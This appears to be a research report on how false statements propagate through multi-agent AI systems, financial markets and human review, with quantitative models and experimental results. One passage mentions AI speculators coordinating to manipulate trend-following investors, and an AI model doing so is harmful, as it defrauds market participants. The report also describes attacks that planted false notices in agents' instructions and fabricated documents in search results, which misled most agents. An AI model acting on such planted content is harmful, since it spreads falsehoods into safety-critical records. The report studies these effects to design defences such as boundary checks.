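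Where the infection starts can matter as much as the threshold. In a network of one central computer linked to a hundred others, with β = 0.05, ρ(*A*) = 10 and βρ(*A*) is only 0.5. An infection that starts at the centre still reaches six computers on average, while one that starts at the edge reaches 1.3. A plant's equipment database is at the centre of a network like this, so it deserves more checking for errors than one engineer's notes.

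### One-way chains

The condition for growth is misleading for a strictly one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the agent before it. No agent's output ever returns to it, so all the eigenvalues of *A* are zero and ρ(*A*) = 0. This means βρ(*A*) can't exceed δ for any β, and the condition implies that a false statement will die out. Yet Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.92 for a chain of agents, and at that value a false statement passes through three links in a single pass with probability 0.92³, or about 78%.

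The two results are consistent because the condition describes the long run. With the δ of 0.005 fitted to the same chain, the first agent would need about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the statement. A technician would have done the job long before then. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) found that real networks in many fields have a structure that lets small disturbances grow strongly for a while, even if the system is stable in the long run.

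Most of the paths from an AI's output to an action in a nuclear plant or a space mission are chains. The probability that a false statement gets through a chain is the product of the escape probabilities of its links, where β is the escape probability of one link. The result depends heavily on where the checks are. If a check at every link caught half of the false statements, β would fall to 0.46, and only about 10% would get through all three links. A single check of the same quality at the end would let through 39%. This difference is the main argument for boundary checks, which verify the output of one stage as it passes to the next.

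The calculation assumes that the links fail independently. If the agents miss the same errors, the chance of passing all three is closer to 92% than to 78%.

A chain of agents can also become a loop without anyone planning it. Adding one link from the last of four agents back to the first raises ρ(*A*) from 0 to 1, which puts the network far above the threshold at β = 0.92. The false valve rating returns this way when a model reads it in the equipment database and includes it in the next summary.

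The model's weakest assumption is that β and δ are constant regardless of what the statement says. Most readers would accept a false rating of 25 bar, but the first engineer to see 2,500 bar would reject it. Hallucinations tend to be plausible, so a β averaged over all errors would be too low for them. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ(*A*)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated measure of risk. It is more useful for comparing two ways of connecting the same agents than for predicting what the agents will do in either case.

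### When the check arrives late

Checking takes time, and in the three-agent example, nearly everyone already holds the false statement when a correction arrives after three rounds. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how a late correction can itself make beliefs unstable.

In this model a belief is a number, such as an estimate of a pressure. Let *e*ₜ be the error in round *t*, meaning the belief minus the true value. Let *k* be the strength of correction, the fraction of an observed error that the verifier tries to remove, and let *d* be the delay in rounds. In the simplest case,

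*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* *e*ₜ₋ₔ

The verifier corrects the error as it was *d* rounds ago. The error settles to zero only if *k* is less than 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), a limit that falls as the delay grows:

| Delay *d*, in rounds | *k* must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

Suppose an agent's estimate has been 10 bar too high for several rounds and the delay is two rounds. With *k* = 0.3, the error goes 10, 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3, −2.6 and then settles towards zero. With *k* = 0.8, it goes 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5. In the second case, the estimate is nearly right after one round, but the verifier is still responding to the original error of 10 and lowers the estimate by another 8 in each of the next two rounds. When the verifier starts raising the estimate, it is already 15.6 bar too low, and the delayed corrections then push it too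 high.

Itkin's full model has many agents. Some always hold the true value, while the rest respond to their neighbours' beliefs as well as to corrections. Mathematically, the network splits into independent parts that each obey an equation like the one above, and the part that corrects itself most slowly sets the limit. If messages between agents arrive as late as the corrections, the neighbours' pull and the correction add together. At a delay of two rounds, a pull of 0.4 and a correction of 0.3 are each stable alone, but their sum of 0.7 exceeds the stability limit of 0.618.

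Weakening the correction leaves a larger error if something keeps pushing beliefs away from the truth, such as a faulty agent that repeats its claim every round. If the push is 1 bar per round, the error settles at 1/*k* bar, where the correction balances the push. A delay of two rounds keeps *k* below 0.618, so the remaining error is at least 1.6 bar. With a delay of five rounds, it is at least 3.5 bar.

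Itkin shows that checking against outside facts removes the oscillation only if nothing keeps pushing beliefs towards error. An estimate can be too high or too low, but a factual answer is only right or wrong, so its error cannot fall below zero. Without a constant push towards error, a late correction therefore cannot overshoot. With one, the error can cycle for ever without going below zero. In one worked example, it repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

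Itkin compared immediate verification with verification delayed by five rounds on 400 factual questions. The study could not determine whether the delay made agents switch more between right and wrong answers, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

The result was clearer for numerical estimates. Software outside the agents calculated a correction with *k* = 0.5 and instructed them to follow it along with the other agents' estimates. With a delay of five rounds, at least 96% of runs in five of the six models overshot the true value in both directions, compared with at most 4% without a delay. In the sixth model, 58% did so with the delay and none without it. The agents evidently pass on a bad correction faithfully, but the software imposed the correction rule that the theory assumes.

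That rule is the weakest assumption. An engineer who learns that a valve is rated for 16 bar, not 25, writes down 16 and does not overshoot to 7. The theory suits quantities that people or programs adjust in steps, such as forecasts, control settings and prices. For a valve rating, the greater danger of a late check is that someone has already used the number. In either case, holding an output back until the check finishes is safer than correcting it afterwards.

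### Forced selling in markets

In a market, a false statement can do damage even after everyone has stopped believing it, because the first fall in price can force people to sell for reasons unrelated to the statement. Suppose that a false story causes a first fall of *F* per cent, and that each fall forces sales which cause a further fall *g* times as large. The total is

*F* + *gF* + *g*²*F* + … = *F*/(1 − *g*)

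If the first fall is 2%, the total is 4% at *g* = 0.5 and 20% at *g* = 0.9. When *g* is near 1, a small rise in it makes a large difference to the total. Draief and colleagues found an upper limit of the same form for epidemics. In a network where every computer has the same number of neighbours, one infected computer leads to at most 1/(1 − βρ(*A*)) infections on average, provided βρ(*A*) is below 1.

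When *g* is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. Prices can't fall by more than 100%, so something outside the model has to stop the fall. The forced sellers may run out of shares, buyers may decide the price is absurdly low, or the exchange may halt trading.

A trader would struggle to tell in time which case applies. After three successive falls starting at 2%, the total is 5.4% if *g* = 0.9 and 6.6% if *g* = 1.1. After ten, the total is 13% and the falls are shrinking if *g* = 0.9, while the total is 32% and the falls are growing if *g* = 1.1.

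Borrowing is one source of *g*. A fund might own $100 of shares, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of loans. Its lender lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the price falls by 1%, the shares are worth $99 and the fund's own money falls to $19. It may now hold only $95 of shares, so it has to sell $4 worth, or about 4% of its holding. If such funds own a tenth of the market, a 1% fall forces them to sell about 0.4% of all shares. This could make *g* 0.5 or 0.9, depending on how far the price must drop to attract buyers for those shares.

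The weakest assumption is therefore that *g* stays the same throughout the fall. Bargain hunters can lower it as prices drop, but it can rise if trading firms that normally buy withdraw, as many did in the flash crash of May 2010. A value of *g* measured on a calm day may be far too low for the day a false story arrives.

The model also doesn't include how long a cascade takes. A cascade of ten falls might take a few seconds if programs make the decisions and a week if fund managers do. The slower cascade gives the company named in the story time to deny it.

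## Experiments that plant false statements among AI models

Researchers plant a false statement among AI models and track whether it reaches the final output. These experiments provide numbers for epidemic models of false statements, such as the chance that a reader accepts a false message. The share of planted statements that survive ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the experiment. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the later models have any way to find out the truth.

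### False figures in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A "researcher" copied figures from a company's official filings, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" turned the results into prose, and a "reviewer" checked the prose for internal consistency. Only the researcher received the filings, and each later agent received only the text from the agent before it. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

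The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about real filings with expert answers. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question. It moved dollar amounts up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In Singh and Pawar's example of what can happen next, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a cost increase from the false figure, the writer blames the increase on the supply chain, and the reviewer approves the paragraph because it is internally consistent.

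Two checkers examined the text after each stage. One was GPT-4o, with instructions to flag suspicious claims but no access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the right answers.

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the number-matching program | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
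| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the analyst's stage. Once an agent has calculated a growth rate from a false figure, a checker has to work backwards from the rate to find the error.

In the final text, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Some of the 82 may no longer have been in the text. In a later experiment without any checks, more than a third of the planted figures were missing from the final report, presumably because an agent had left them out.

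### Checks between agents

In that later experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the whole chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. With a number-matching check at the end, 58.4% did. When the same kind of check followed each of the first three agents and passed corrections to the next one, 16.2% did. The share of reports without any planted error was 20% with the end check and 69% with the checks between agents.

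This is the best experimental evidence for boundary checks, but it probably overstates their benefit. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, so it had little chance of reducing how many survived. An editor who finds a wrong number on the last page would normally send the report back. In the first experiment, the number-matching program still found 67% of the errors in the final text, so an end check that could send reports back might have removed most of them.

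The checks also had reference values to compare with. A plant with every valve rating in a reliable, machine-readable file could run the same kind of check, but it would have less need for an AI summary of the ratings.

The corrected reports scored slightly lower for quality, at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the end check. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one. But the score measured only internal consistency, so a consistent report built on a false figure could score higher than one that left the figure out.

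### Why the escape probabilities don't multiply

The three boundary checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, which gives escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Their product is about 10.6%, which is comparable to the 16.2% of errors that survived in the second experiment. The 23.7% from the first experiment is not comparable because that chain ran on another model without boundary checks, and the figure counts errors that two outside checkers missed.

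Singh and Pawar attribute this smaller gap to formatting, since a program may fail to match "$71.2 billion" with "71.2B". But their results point to a more general cause, since multiplying works only for independent checks and these clearly weren't. All three together caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the check after the researcher caught alone. The other 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. About 94% of the errors that passed the check after the researcher also passed the other two, compared with the 43% that independent checks would have let through.

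Eighty false figures got past all three checks, probably because the checks used the same matching method. If one check missed a figure because of its format, the others often would too. Only 56 of the 80 were in the final reports, because the rest disappeared without a check catching them.

An organisation that can afford a second check would therefore do better to add a different kind of check than to repeat the first one later in the process.

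### Chains that reduce errors

Other chains of agents improve their answers. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had models write and revise answers on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The main experiment measured the models' own errors, with no false statements planted. Half of its 500 runs used two agents and half used three. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers.

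Jamshidi and colleagues split every answer into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The models seem to have worked in the same order in every run of the main experiment, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's average score matches the average for the last position in a three-agent chain to six decimal places. Llama also had the best scores of the three, so part of the improvement may come from switching models.

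A separate test varied the order in which the models answered. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it came first and about 0.33 when it came last, so 0.09 of the original 0.15 fall occurred even with the same model. Seeing two earlier answers therefore appears to help.

The score is harder to interpret. The method counts a claim as unsupported if it has no close match in a list of reference facts, even if the claim is true. A vaguer answer can therefore get a better score, which would explain why accuracy and the hallucination score fell together. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they found that the later agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In about 4% of cases, it corrupted or removed correct information.

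The three-agent chain was also less accurate than a single model that could consult documents. The single model scored 0.798 in one comparison and 0.815 in another, while the chain scored 0.769.

### Where the statement enters

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for connecting AI agents. In each, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up using the false notice, even in some where one agent reviewed the others' work.

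By contrast, when they inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in few or none of the runs in most settings. The worst case was a framework working on multi-step calculations, where the rate was 47%. The two tests used different claims and scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of where the false claim entered. But they suggest that agents question their instructions much less than they question messages from other agents.

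The spread of a false notice also depended on where it was planted. Two of the frameworks have a central agent that hands out work, and a notice planted there reached all the agents in both. When Xie and colleagues planted it with an ordinary worker, the rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Epidemic models predict this pattern for a hub.

Later corrections left more contaminated work to undo. On average, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds.

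### Tracking where claims came from

Xie and colleagues also built software that sits between the agents and records where every claim came from. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with the claims it has already confirmed. It passes on any claim that follows from the confirmed ones, and sends any claim that contradicts them back to the agent that made it, together with the evidence. Depending on how much checking the operator chooses, it either looks up any other claim in a knowledge base or passes it on labeled as unverified.

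In tests with plain false messages in three frameworks, the software kept 92.5% to 100% of final outputs free of the planted claim, compared with 73% to 100% when the agents only reviewed their own work. The gap was much larger when the average included tests with messages written to deceive: the software kept 89% to 94% of outputs clean, depending on the setting, and self-review kept 32% clean. The plain-message results are the better guide to hallucinations, which nobody writes to deceive. The software's strictest setting processed about four and a half times as much text as self-review for each usable result.

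Flagging errors without blocking them had almost no effect. With flagging alone, 3% of outputs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no protection. If a plant's software had marked the 25 bar rating as doubtful but still entered it in the database, the next engineer would probably have used it anyway.

Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base for their own test tasks. A real plant's knowledge base would have more gaps, so more claims would go through with only the "unverified" label.

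### One false document in a pile of true ones

Research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily false documents could mislead these agents. They used 100 research tasks and two open-source agents, each running on three different models. For each task, they added fabricated documents to the search results, all supporting the same false conclusion.

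None of the reports reached the false conclusion without a fabricated document, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference, with rates of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a higher rate with a single fabrication, among agents in a simulated social network. The agents accepted a claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

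How the documents looked had more effect than how many there were. Documents styled as academic papers misled the agents in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for social media posts with the same false conclusion. AI-written technical documents usually look more like academic papers than social media posts.

Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the false documents were available from the start, and in 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that gets the documents early may still come across something that contradicts them before it writes.

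Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each with access to a search engine, had all identified it as misleading. Three of the five were the models on which the agents ran, so the agents' models could recognise the documents as false when asked to check them, but they often didn't check while doing research.

Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies on one of the agents. They told it to verify evidence as it worked, and they had a second agent check the finished report. Together, the remedies lowered the adoption rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model. For one model, the combination did slightly worse than either remedy alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the same false document and take it as confirmation.

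### The 17-fold figure

The claim that uncoordinated AI agents amplify errors 17-fold comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study that did not plant any errors. It compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. In the uncoordinated teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. These teams had an error amplification of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

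The 17.2 figure is an estimate of how much extra computing work came from coordination failures, based on logs of the agents' activity. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks. Uncoordinated teams failed 63%, or about 1.2 times as many. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the estimate had no significant relationship with performance.

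The figure is also poor evidence of how errors spread, because agents in an uncoordinated team never read each other's messages. One agent's false statement can end up in the joint answer, but it can't mislead the other agents.

The results on whole tasks are more useful. Teams with a coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because different agents could look into different sources at the same time. But they lowered the success rate from 57% to 28% on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before. Much nuclear and spaceflight work also has steps that depend on each other.

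### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of the errors | Could later agents find the truth? | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Planted figures | No, unless a check supplied it | False figures in the final report | 60.7% without checks, 16.2% with boundary checks |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Often, from their training | Weakly supported claims | Average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 |
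| Xie and colleagues | A notice planted in one agent's instructions | Rarely | Agents using the notice | All agents in five of six frameworks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Planted documents | Yes, by searching | Reports adopting the false conclusion | 54.7% with one document |
| Kim and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | It depended on the task | Extra work from poor coordination | 17.2 times without coordination |

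Experiments with planted errors measure what happens after a mistake occurs. Estimating how many errors reach the end of a real chain also requires knowing how often they occur at the start. If ten figures in every thousand were false at the start and Singh and Pawar's rates applied, about six of the ten would reach the final report without checks, and between one and two with boundary checks. Experiments on the models' own mistakes reflect both how often errors occur and how often they reach the end, and also count new errors that later agents add.

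The kind of false statement probably matters most to whether a model catches it. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from memory, but no model could do that for the pressure rating of one valve in one plant. Singh and Pawar saw a smaller version of this effect when they asked five models to find the false figures at the earliest stage without access to the filings. The best model found 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could plausibly be billions higher or lower.

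The improvement that Jamshidi and colleagues found is encouraging for general knowledge, but equipment data looks more like the figures in the financial reports. An extra agent that hasn't seen the manufacturer's file can make a sentence about the valve clearer without making it more likely to be true.

### Many traders and one false story

In markets, a false statement can reach thousands of AI traders at the same moment, without first passing from one model to another. In July 2026, Tobias Adrian, the departing chief financial economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned that AI could lead to herding, in which traders all buy or sell together, and to flash crashes, which are very fast, deep falls in prices. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German news report on Adrian's essay, links the danger to concentration.

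If many funds relied on the same AI model, one mistake could make them all sell at once. Suppose 1,000 funds each use a model to check a false story and sell if the model classifies it as true, which happens 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 50 funds sell, and almost never more than 75. If all the funds use the same model and get the same answer, usually none of them sells, but 5% of the time all 1,000 do. The average number of sellers is 50 in both cases, but a market crash is much more likely in the second.

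Experiments with AI traders have so far produced milder results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models. In these experiments, each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to trade. People sometimes ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The models did this less often and relied mainly on their private information, but instructions to maximise profit could still make them herd when following the others was the best strategy.

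This doesn't refute Adrian, because the experiment gave the traders different hints, while a false news story gives them all the same one. Traders who never copy each other can still sell together if they all read the same sentence and interpret it the same way. Hansen and Lee's result is reassuring about panics that spread from trader to trader, but it has little bearing on a mistake they all make at once.

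Different instructions can make copies of the same model behave somewhat differently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira assigned different strategies to language models in a simulated stock market. The models kept to their strategies, and the market produced both sensible price movements and bubbles. A fund looking for bargains and a fund following trends might therefore react differently to the same false story. But if both believed that a company had lost its main customer, the fund looking for bargains might not consider the stock cheap even after its price fell.

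Well-informed traders might not push the price back either. Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein studied AI speculators facing investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), such speculators could coordinate to manipulate those investors. So if a false story lowered the price, a speculator who knew the truth could have a reason to sell first and buy back later at a lower price, instead of buying immediately and ending the fall.

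People watching the market might also find mistakes harder to recognise. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues on theoretical grounds that AI agents can learn how humans think while humans can't reliably predict the agents, and that this can make prices less informative. If a share fell 8% in a minute, a human trader wouldn't know whether the agents had found real bad news or misread a press release. Brunnermeier proposes separating markets so that people can trade in one without AI agents.

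In November, Adrian was still naming AI among the threats to financial stability. *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026) lists it alongside leverage, or trading with borrowed money. Leverage could turn a fall in prices caused by a shared mistake into forced selling.

Adrian's warning is plausible, but the experiments haven't established how large the effect would be. Researchers could measure it directly by giving one false story to several hundred AI traders, using a single model for all of them in some runs and many different models in others, and comparing how far the price fell.

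### What the laboratory leaves out

The agents in these experiments worked almost entirely with text. In a nuclear plant, someone eventually works on the valve that a false rating describes, and may notice a different number on the nameplate or remember the last test. That makes a plant safer than Singh and Pawar's chain, in which no agent after the researcher could look anything up. But their experiment ended when the report was finished, whereas a false rating can stay unnoticed in a plant's records for decades.

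The planted errors were also fairly large. Singh and Pawar didn't test dollar amounts that were off by less than 15%, and their checks ignored differences under 2%. Such a check would miss a database entry of 433 °C for a steel vessel whose temperature limit is 425 °C. Most of the models were also old by late 2026. Newer models generally make fewer mistakes, but they too lack access to figures they haven't been given.

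Spacecraft engineers can rehearse commands in a simulator, which is a far stronger test than asking another language model whether the plan looks right. This is the main difference from the experiments, where none of the agent chains had a comparable check. During a landing, though, the false value may be an altitude that the onboard software receives and acts on within a fraction of a second. Experiments in which agents exchange paragraphs can't measure how a landing program would respond to a false altitude.

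On a real exchange, people lose money when they believe a false story and can make money by recognising one, so they have a reason to check. The models in these experiments didn't have that reason. A simulated market will also underestimate the severity of a crash if its designer assumes that trading firms never withdraw from the market.

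## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the error

People review most AI outputs before they affect a reactor or spacecraft, and unlike the AI agents in the chain experiments, they can check the equipment itself, for example by looking at a valve. In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure how often people make such checks. Airliners by then already had computers that monitored the other instruments.

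### The cockpit experiments

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights. On one flight, the warning system announced an engine fire that didn't exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

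Skitka, in *Automation*, reports a simpler experiment with a control group. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid was silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

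| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown them that each one was wrong. On average they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors.

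A later experiment suggests that they simply hadn't looked. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges indicated faults in different engines, and told them how reliable each source was. The bias disappeared, and most students chose the more reliable source. An engineer who saw a photograph of the nameplate next to the AI's "25 bar" would probably believe the nameplate too, but someone would first have to fetch the photograph.

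Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no significant difference in how many events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. A plant that counts two signatures as two independent checks may therefore be overestimating how much the second one helps.

### Professionals who got planted errors

Medicine has the best recent trials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.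 About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, the drop on those cases was about twice the average. But every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did make that comparison. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. These errors were no more common under time limits, but they were larger.

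Two other studies of doctors had conflicting results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

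By contrast, wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation didn't lower primary care physicians' accuracy in a skin diagnosis study with nearly 800 participants, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that such advice cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Xu's explanation is that physicians compare the AI's reasoning with knowledge that laypeople don't have.

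If that is right, nuclear engineers are less protected than their experience suggests. Someone who has worked with valves for thirty years may know no more than a layperson about the rating of one particular valve.

Small errors are also harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, and they wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings.

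### Stein's argument about nuclear safety review

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) applies this kind of evidence to the regulators who review nuclear safety documents. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that automation bias is a problem of people and organisations rather than of AI models.

The argument is that staff would soon abandon a tool that was often wrong, but with one that is nearly always right, they learn to see checking as a waste of time. When the AI flags nothing, they take that as evidence that the document has no problem, and they lose practice at reviewing without the tool. If several people review a document, each may assume that another has checked it. A tool that is 95% accurate could therefore do the most damage after its users have learned to trust it.

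Stein accepts that slow reviews have advantages over decisions in a cockpit. Reviewers have months, their work passes through several layers of review, and they must write down their reasons. But a written justification copied from the AI's reasoning provides little protection, and a team can develop bad habits over those months.

Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, and the experiments Stein cites mostly cover cockpits and clinics. The idea that reviewers' habits erode over years is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The best evidence that people review less carefully when the AI is more accurate comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters given the better AI judged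 the résumés less accurately than those given the worse one. They also spent less time on them, according to a summary from Innovation Growth Lab.

### A thousand outputs with 5 or 200 errors

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 AI outputs, at 20 a day. Ana's AI produces 200 false outputs, so she receives about four a day. Ben's produces only 5, so he receives about one every two weeks. The first 100 outputs Ben checks have a 59% chance of containing no errors.

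At the rates in *EduPanel*, both reviewers would catch 44% of errors and dispute 10% of correct outputs. Ana would dispute 168 outputs, 88 of them wrong, and learn that a suspicion is worth following up. Ben would dispute about 102, only two of them wrong. He would learn that following up a suspicion is almost never worthwhile, and would probably start to let doubtful outputs go.

Experiments on searching for rare objects show the same thing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss targets more often when they are rare.

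But Ben's employer is still better off. Ana lets 112 false outputs through, while Ben would let through only 5 even if he stopped reading altogether. Ana would have to catch at least 196 of the 200 to do better. A more accurate AI can make the final result worse, as it did for Dell'Acqua's recruiters, but the error rates of their two AIs presumably didn't differ forty-fold.

Stein's worry is more serious if an organisation responds to a better AI by giving it more work or removing other checks. With 40,000 outputs, Ben's AI would also produce 200 errors, and Ben would be a less alert reviewer than Ana. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the same point about a government agency. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

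Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each output. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are false, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes of work it causes if nobody finds it. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that an output still contains an unnoticed error is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). One more minute finds about 1/κ of those errors and saves *c* − *R* minutes for each, so checking is worthwhile until

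*q*e^(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The right-hand side doesn't contain *q*, so a reviewer who spends the ideal amount of time checking lets the same share of errors through however good the AI is. This holds until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, which gives a limit of 0.85%. Ana should spend about 16 minutes checking each output and would let through 8 or 9 errors. Ben's AI already has an error rate below the limit, so Ben shouldn't check at all, and 5 errors get through. The better AI saves over 260 hours of checking but lets through only three or four fewer errors.

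If an error caused 1,000 hours of work instead of ten, Ben should spend about 20 minutes on every output. With 20 outputs, that is nearly seven hours of careful reading a day for one error every two weeks. The model assumes that Ben is as attentive in his hundredth hour as in his first, which the baggage-screening results make hard to believe.

In this model, overconfident reviewers let more errors through. If Ana thought errors were ten times rarer than they are, she would check for about four minutes and miss 85 errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

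### Remedies

Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's, but only for conclusions that matter to safety, because this uses up much of the time the AI saves. An engineer who has already looked up the valve's rating doesn't need the AI's summary for it. Still, looking up the few numbers that could cause a failure if wrong would be a small burden compared with a cracked valve.

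The evidence that planting known errors makes people more vigilant is weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

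Planted errors are more useful for measuring reviewers, which is how Stein proposes to use them. Ben's employer can't learn much from 5 real errors, but with 50 planted ones it could tell a reviewer who catches 20 from one who catches 40. Someone must then remove every planted error, or the test will put false ratings into the equipment database.

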